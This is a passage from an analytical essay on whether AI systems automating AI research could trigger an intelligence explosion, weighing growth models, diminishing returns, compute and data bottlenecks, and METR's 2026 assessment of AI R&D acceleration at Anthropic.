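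Better measurements would not remove the problem, because a blow-up depends on feedback over the whole range from the present level to infinity, and the feedback measured today can later strengthen or weaken. If A improves at a rate of e<sup>A</sup>, for instance, and starts at zero, it has reached only 4.6 when 99 per cent of the time to infinity has passed. Ord still counts feedback stronger than r = 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and weaker feedback as evidence against one, but he thinks both are limited evidence.

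The generation time may be more informative, since it gives some idea of how much further the loop can speed up. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the two main stages of training a model. Falling generation times would be a warning, though they would not show how far they could fall.

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the "probably". The theorem alone can't support that view. It rules out an infinity, but it allows an explosion that stops far above human ability as well as one that fades after a few rounds.

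## Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits

The general growth equation doesn't specify how strongly progress responds to capability, and the response could weaken for several reasons. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, which would weaken the loop gradually. Research may also need things that thinking can't replace, such as chips, data and time, and a shortage of one of them could stop the loop in the middle of what looked like a takeoff. Some quantities also have a maximum, but it might matter only after machines were already far more capable than people.

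### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an essay for MIT's *Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called the problem of harder ideas the "complexity brake". They argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further, so progress should slow down where Kurzweil expected it to speed up. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be endlessly complicated, because the human genome holds only about 50 million bytes of information after compression.

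Kurzweil's reply did not address one weakness in Allen's argument, which assumed that programmers would need a deep theory of human thought before they could build anything comparable. The companies that trained language models managed without one. But the complexity brake has held up well as a claim about research in general. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies it to AI companies. He expects models to become central to their work, but he also expects friction to use up much of the gain, because adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and loss.

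Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured diminishing returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014, but only with the eighteenfold rise in effort that Thorstad cited against Bostrom. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7 per cent a year, halving every ten years. In the American economy as a whole, it halved about every thirteen years.

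These figures don't rule out runaway growth by themselves, since they come from a time when people did all the research.

### Machine researchers in Jones's equation

Jones had published a suitable equation in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1 − β</sup>

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The equation contains two penalties. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β (beta), which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate is proportional to 1/A<sup>β</sup>, so it falls as technology improves. Steady growth then needs more and more researchers, as it did in the chip industry.

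Now suppose that machines do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a unit of computing power can do, and let C be the computing power available for it. The research workforce is then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>

If C stays constant, this is the general growth equation with a growth exponent r of 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away when r is above 1, that is, when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, but ideas become harder to find, which divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by 19 per cent. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers it by 16 per cent.

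Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since A measures only how efficiently a machine does work that a human researcher could do. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because machines could also research ways to make themselves cleverer.

Several papers use r for the ratio λ/β instead of the growth exponent. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, but the same ratio can go with different exponents. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. If λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1, the ratio is still 1.2 but the exponent is only 1.02, so growth accelerates much more slowly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the ratio the return to R&D, meaning the number of times a technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. When progress is steady, one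 can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the effort.

Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts on chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, a return of about five doublings in transistor count for each doubling of effort. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, and chips are the most common example of diminishing returns. Yet they would easily satisfy the condition for runaway growth if machines could do all the research and needed nothing else. The American economy would fall well short of that condition.

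| Field | Return to research (λ/β) | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | About 5 | Figures of Bloom and colleagues |
| American economy | About a third | Bloom and colleagues |
| AI software | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| AI algorithms | About 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth argued from historical evidence that feedback in AI software could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The range in the table comes from a model Davidson built with Thomas Houlden for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The model keeps the computing power for experiments constant. Its middle value is above 1, but the range runs from a loop that fades quickly to one that accelerates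 sharply.

Cunningham and colleagues base their lower figure on estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also grows about threefold a year. These rates put the figure exactly on the dividing line, so even a small error in either one would change the conclusion.

A feedback loop that fades can still bring a great deal of change. Suppose that automation makes algorithmic progress eight times as fast at first, and that each doubling of efficiency then lowers the growth rate by 16 per cent. The growth rate won't return to its old level until software is about 4,000 times as efficient as at the start. If efficiency used to triple each year, software would reach that point in a little over three years instead of seven and a half. So even if λ is smaller than β, which would rule out a runaway, there could still be a few very disruptive years.

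The other penalty may be severe for machines. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running many agents in parallel gets through many problems quickly but helps much less with problems too hard for one agent, where the gains often shrink fast and may stop. In Jones's equation this means a low λ, and models that predict an explosion usually use a much higher value. He allows that the experimental evidence is thin. It also comes from present agents, and better ways of dividing the work might raise λ.

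### When computers are the scarce input

Jones's equation contains only researchers, but AI research also needs computers to test ideas. If a laboratory has enough computers for ten experiments a day, and every idea needs one experiment of a fixed size, it can test only ten ideas a day whether it has ten researchers or a thousand. Labour and computing power are then complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. But perhaps the extra researchers could choose experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones, and to that extent they would substitute for computers.

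The elasticity of substitution, which decided the outcome in Nordhaus's model of the economy, measures how easily one input can replace another. The table below uses the standard formula with equal weight on labour and computing power, and holds computing power fixed while the number of researchers rises.

| Number of researchers | Research effort, elasticity ½ | Research effort, elasticity 1 | Research effort, elasticity 2 |
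|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times as many | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of ½, no number of machine researchers can more than double the effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when the loop would produce runaway growth. If the elasticity is above one, the condition is still that λ is greater than β. If it is exactly one, the condition is harder to meet because λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research. If it is below one, growth can run away only if ideas get *easier* to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

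Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of four companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They used headcounts, the rental price of chips, and wages taken from financial statements and job advertisements. If a company buys much more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, it can evidently substitute computing power for employees.

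In the baseline version, the elasticity is 2.58, which makes computers and researchers strong substitutes. The second version counts experiments instead of calculations, based on the assumption that researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. This lowers the elasticity to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

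The two versions give different results because they measure computing in different units. In both, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. A single calculation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, so companies seem to have shifted towards the cheaper input, as they would if the two were substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. When computing is measured in experiments, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

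The data don't really show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the baseline, but if the baseline were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and it did. The baseline is also less robust than they suggest. They report similar results in every check, but when they calculated computing prices another way, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

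Their weakest figure is the amount of computing used for research. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assume it was always one third of the amount used for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI put about 90 per cent of its research and development computing into experiments that year and 10 per cent into final training runs. An incorrect ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed, the version that counts experiments could be badly wrong. It would also help to know how far researchers can trust small experiments. If machines became better than people at predicting the behaviour of a large model from a small one, the shortage of large experiments would matter less.

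### The slowest task sets the pace

The same problem arises among the tasks that make up research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones divide production into many tasks that can't easily replace one another. The tasks that remain slow limit growth, however fast the automated ones become. Suppose 90 per cent of research time goes on work that machines can do a thousand times as fast. The whole project speeds up less than tenfold, because the other 10 per cent still takes as long as before. If machines can do 99 per cent of the work at that speed, the project speeds up about 90 times. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, and someone watching a half-automated laboratory could easily underestimate what full automation would do.

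Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". In one example, training a model requires two processes that each use half the total computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and the spurt would end there. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and less with new designs for whole models. The loop could then accelerate in a narrow range of skills, such as programming and mathematics, without much effect on the rest of the economy.

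Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they had large computers to test them on. With a fixed supply of computing power, they might have looked for different algorithms.

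Data is another possible bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why machines can supply much of their own training material in mathematics and programming. Checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a model can generate many problems and keep the solutions that pass. Few other subjects allow this. Some researchers think most apparent algorithmic progress came from better data, in which case faster algorithm research would help less than Jones's equation suggests. Others think algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, and they don't expect a shortage.

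The time needed for testing limits how much greater intelligence can speed up discovery. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates agents that search for discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent picks promising hypotheses more often, but each test takes just as long. When useful hypotheses are rare, an agent that always picks the best one is at most ten times as fast as an agent that does so a tenth of the time. In a setting where physical tests took a hundred times as long as digital ones, even the agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

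The tenfold cap follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, under which an agent can choose tests but can't invent quicker ones or learn more from each result. His point about waiting is sounder, because a cleverer scientist can't make a crop grow or a clinical trial finish at the speed of software. AI research is mostly digital, as Luuk acknowledges, so this objection applies less to the self-improvement loop than to what machines could do with their intelligence afterwards, although a large training run still takes weeks or months.

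Revenue from AI can relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. It argues that loops that include chip technology or production as well as software might accelerate even if software alone could not. These wider loops would also be slower, because they require building factories.

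In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general condition for growth to accelerate when several feedback loops reinforce one another, and showed that no single loop has to be strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6 per cent and chip research by 0.5 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6 per cent and software research by 0.5 per cent. Progress in either technology alone would fade, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, research on each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates.

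### How high are the ceilings?

Many feedback loops eventually reach a limit. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (Am I Stronger Yet?) gives the examples of smartphones, whose sales soared until the market was saturated, and invasive species, which spread until they fill the available territory. AI has several possible limits, some closer than others.

Some algorithms can hardly improve. Mathematicians have proved that any method of sorting a list by comparing items needs a minimum number of comparisons, and common methods already come close to that minimum. Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code already using 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as good. Training as a whole has had far more room to improve. They say algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

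Hardware has physical limits too. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that ordinary silicon chips could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as the best of that time, after which engineers would need a different kind. Human writing may run out sooner. Epoch estimated in 2024 that AI companies would use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032 if they kept enlarging their training sets at the same rate.

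Prediction has limits that more intelligence can't remove. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they spoil a weather forecast. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about twenty days. In an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, Pinker argues more broadly that any intelligent system's abilities depend on knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his own case needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that models will at some point surpass people. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks machines can't surpass us, but Pinker's argument is still an objection to the idea that a mind could quickly work everything out from first principles.

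Even if progress has a limit, we can say little about the size of the change without knowing where that limit is. Researchers at Forethought think a feedback loop in software alone could gain about thirteen orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, equal to about 27 years of progress at the recent pace of threefold a year. The estimate is speculative, but even a limit a thousand times lower would allow a ten-billionfold gain.

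### How strong is the loop now?

Two estimates from September 2026 are attempts to combine these effects into one number. In both, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though the size of the shortfall differs.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms. If the product is above 1, the feedback loop keeps AI progress accelerating. They set the return to research at 1, as in the table above, and measure capability with Epoch's capability index. From past models they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop reaches the threshold if each point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, because 4.5 points then double the effective research effort, which eventually doubles efficiency again. Claude Opus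 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15 per cent.

The estimate of the actual productivity gain per point comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. At that time AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At this rate, each doubling of efficiency leads to a little over half a further doubling. These successive effects add up to a finite total, so the loop would slightly more than double the effect of any outside improvement, such as hiring more people, without causing runaway growth.

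This result is more fragile than the comparison of 9 with 15 suggests, and the uncertainty runs in both directions:

- The engineers probably overestimated their gains, as Cunningham and colleagues say. METR surveyed technical workers more widely and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that is only 2 to 4 per cent a point.
- The 9 per cent is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.
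- Some researchers estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise as models improve. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

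The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, where the threshold is 1, its present strength would be 0.1 to 0.2, enough to add only about 11 to 25 per cent to the effect of an outside improvement. If METR's more modest survey results replace the fourfold gain in Cunningham's calculation, the loop comes out three and a half to seven times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range.

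Naam's argument rests on diminishing returns at every step, and he adds evidence from inside OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. He infers that they are far from completing the weeks of work that a real project needs. The substitution L = CA requires machines to replace human researchers, and this is good evidence that they haven't. It is weaker evidence about the loop's strength, since a tool that needs frequent help can still make its user much faster.

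Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out the debate that followed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas sided with Naam, because each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. On the other side, METR guessed in a later report on Anthropic that AI had caused most of a recent acceleration there. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because in both fields machines can check their answers and practise thousands of times. In mathematics, they went from arithmetic mistakes to major proofs within three years. He expects automated researchers to work ten times as fast as people and around the clock, so each would do about fifty times as much in a week.

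That fiftyfold gain would enter Jones's equation as a larger L. With λ at ½, progress would be about seven times as fast at first, but later progress would still depend on whether λ is greater than β. If experiments and researchers are complements, as in the first column of the elasticity table, the gain would less than double the research effort. Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest here, because a machine can check a proof in moments, but testing whether a new training method works on a large model usually requires training one.

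## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

The September estimates of the loop's strength could use only what AI companies had chosen to publish. In November 2026, METR reported its findings from eleven weeks of studying one company's private figures. These findings are the best evidence so far on whether the loop is running, although outsiders can check very little of them.

Anyone who claims that AI is speeding up its own development needs to observe three things:

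1. AI systems do a growing share of AI R&D.
2. Capability rises faster as a result.
3. The gain feeds the next round, so that each generation of systems speeds up research by more than the last one did.

None of these guarantees the next. A company's models might write ten times as much code while its researchers wait just as long for experiments to finish. Capability might rise faster because the company bought more chips. AI assistance might also double the pace of progress once and never raise it again. A graph of capability would then bend once and continue as a steeper straight line, which would be a big change, but progress would not keep accelerating.

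### How much of the work AI does

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

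Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the figure still implies a large gain in researchers' output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applies several standard economic models. In all of them, a researcher's total output more than doubles. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of one, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of only a third, the factor is the cube root, which is 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

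His assumption about the value of a line of code is the weak point, because people who can produce code with little effort will ask for code that was not worth writing before. METR (2026) tried to allow for this in its survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April, by asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand. This would count as many hours saved, even though the researcher might never have built the dashboard without AI.

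In September Anthropic published a more direct measure, the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work in that category, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. I think the increase is better evidence than the level, because lenient ratings could make the level too high, but they would have to become more lenient over the six months to produce the increase.

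Agents working alone have done less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and people may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues distinguished between running experiments and knowing which ones are worth running, and the result fits that distinction.

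### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence that capability is rising faster comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, internal surveys and records of what Anthropic spent on running AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

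METR measured capability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. The index uses scores from many models and benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, and can still measure progress after every model passes an older one. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

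The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting lines to the scores. METR also allows for doubts about the index in its overall judgement, which is therefore less precise. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how much the answer depends on the method.

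| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with its newest unreleased models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without those models | 1.7 |
| Range from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

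Every row is above 1, so some acceleration seems likely, but an acceleration as small as the lowest figures would be easy to miss. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes the finding somewhat more credible, since the researchers were not looking to confirm what they already believed.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic keeps increasing that computing power, which explains part of its overall progress. But if every tenfold increase adds the same number of points to the index, a company that increases its computing power tenfold every two years will gain points at a steady rate. To gain them faster, it would have to increase its computing power faster than before. METR saw the figures for training in many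 areas and concluded that this was not the explanation. The acceleration could still have come from extra staff, better data, more computing power for experiments or new training methods.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the present increase in the pace of progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI is responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's contribution must have grown since then.

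Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping people rather than doing research on its own, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. This agrees with the two rejected papers. It also shows that waiting for full automation would be a mistake. METR (2026) had made this point in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, objecting that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

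### How far to trust the result

The most serious problem is that few people can check the full evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not public. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The published case therefore rests largely on the index, while METR's confidence rests partly on material it can't describe. METR acknowledges that much of this material has more than one plausible interpretation, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

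Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The defence is reasonable, but it means that outsiders are least likely to see the most important evidence.

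It is also unclear whether Anthropic would want the number to be high or low. A company about to sell shares to the public might want investors to hear that its progress has doubled. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

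The August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, so the public wording was accurate but told readers very little.

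The measurement has two further problems. The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at work whose quality is a matter of opinion. METR is also unsure whether Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. It lists possible errors in the other direction too, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and gains on the index have sometimes understated how much more models can do in practice.

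The figure that attracted the most attention came from employees' own reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People gave their answers little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

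METR has good reason to distrust answers of this kind. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a trial METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but people are probably no better now at judging how much time they have saved.

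The trial is also hard to repeat. METR (2026) reported in February that newer data pointed to a real speed-up, but that the method had become unreliable because it depends on programmers who will still do a random selection of their work without AI.

Even a real speed-up in engineering produces a smaller speed-up in a company's overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, and the resulting speed-up in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. If METR is right, the overall effect has become much larger since then.

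### The frontier as a whole

A doubling at one leading company should eventually show up in the best models available from any company. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry by fitting several curves, including a single straight line and a hyperbola, to data from 2023 onward. It then checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of its four measures: the capability index, the logarithm of METR's task length, and an index made from mathematics tests.

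On those three measures, two separate straight lines fit the data better than a hyperbola, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Performance jumped once with the arrival of reasoning models, then improved about two to three times as fast as before. People devised the new training method, so this acceleration did not need AI to do AI research, and a steeper trend alone does not prove that AI is speeding up its own development.

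The shift to reasoning models may also affect METR's baseline. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, a little over halfway through the period that METR uses for comparison. If the earlier trend is set at 1 and the later trend was 2.5 times as steep, the average over the whole period would be about 1.6. Progress that continued on the later trend would look about 1.6 times as fast as the baseline, even with no help from AI. The single jump between the two trends would raise the baseline and shrink this effect, and METR had far better data than these round numbers. Still, an unusual starting period could produce much of the result.

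Since reasoning models arrived, the best public models have stayed close to the trend. Epoch's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, which is slightly above the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the period since 2024 but far from double that rate.

Unreleased models explain part of the difference between this and METR's finding. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but that the newer internal models rule this out. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by reaching a level that others have already shown to be possible. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which fits this explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an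 AI acceleration?*, Todd considers catching up, chance and extra computing power as rival explanations for an earlier jump in scores.

Todd also shows how an industry's total revenue can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises. By his figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

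### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Ord shares Walsh's worry about scales, and the two best-known measures of AI progress illustrate it. Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, by about 15 points a year. Over the same period, METR's task length has doubled about every 89 days. Both measures cover much the same models, and on these figures each doubling of task length corresponds to a gain of about 3.7 points on Epoch's index.

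The value of r in the growth equation, dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, depends on what A measures. It is 0 if A is the index, which improves at a constant rate, and 1 if A is task length. Asking whether r is above 1 therefore makes no sense until A is defined. For the feedback loop, A should measure how much research a system can do.

Changing the scale can also make a gradual acceleration appear or disappear. It can't remove a sudden bend, but a single year of uncertain scores isn't enough to tell a sudden bend from a gradual one.

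A scale can run to infinity while nothing very dramatic happens. Suppose an agent makes unrecoverable mistakes at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour that the task would take a person. It then completes half of all tasks that would take a person 6.9 hours (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.1). If steady engineering lowers the error rate by 0.02 a year, the rate falls to zero over five years, and the length of the tasks that the agent completes half the time grows to infinity.

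| Year | Fatal errors per hour | Task length at 50 per cent success (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The error rate falls in a straight line, but the task length follows a hyperbola, which is the case r = 2. In year 5 the agent never fails at this kind of task, however long the task is, but it may be unable to do any other kind. A pocket calculator with enough memory could add a column of figures of any length without being generally intelligent. An infinite task length would therefore be a mathematical singularity in the measure, but would not by itself be evidence of a technological singularity.

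The tasks behind METR's measure are narrower than its name suggests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 66 of the original 170 tasks consisted of a single step, and that none of the models in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messiest half, the tasks most like real work. Models have improved greatly since, so that result is little evidence of what they can do now, but there is still doubt about what the headline figure measures. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but by May it regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it had too few tasks long enough to test the best models.

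### Has the gain fed the next round?

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, and it concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it says it is not confident in its current view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders are least able to judge this part of the assessment because Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

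One reason the question is open is that the near-doubling METR measured could mean either that the speed-up is almost over or that it could go much further. If the employees' twelvefold estimate, weak as it is, were accurate, and researchers and computing power were complements with an elasticity of ½, as in the earlier table, a twelvefold increase in research labour would raise research effort by a factor of only 1.85. That is almost exactly the acceleration METR measured, and it would leave little room for more because the ceiling is 2. If the true gain per person is nearer twofold, Anthropic is turning almost all of it into faster progress, and better models could push the pace much higher.

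The total progress made in one year also can't show whether AI assistance has raised the pace once or the pace is still rising. A steady pace of 1.9 times the old rate produces 1.9 years' worth of old progress in a year, and so does a pace that climbs evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate. In the second case, the pace may keep rising after the year ends.

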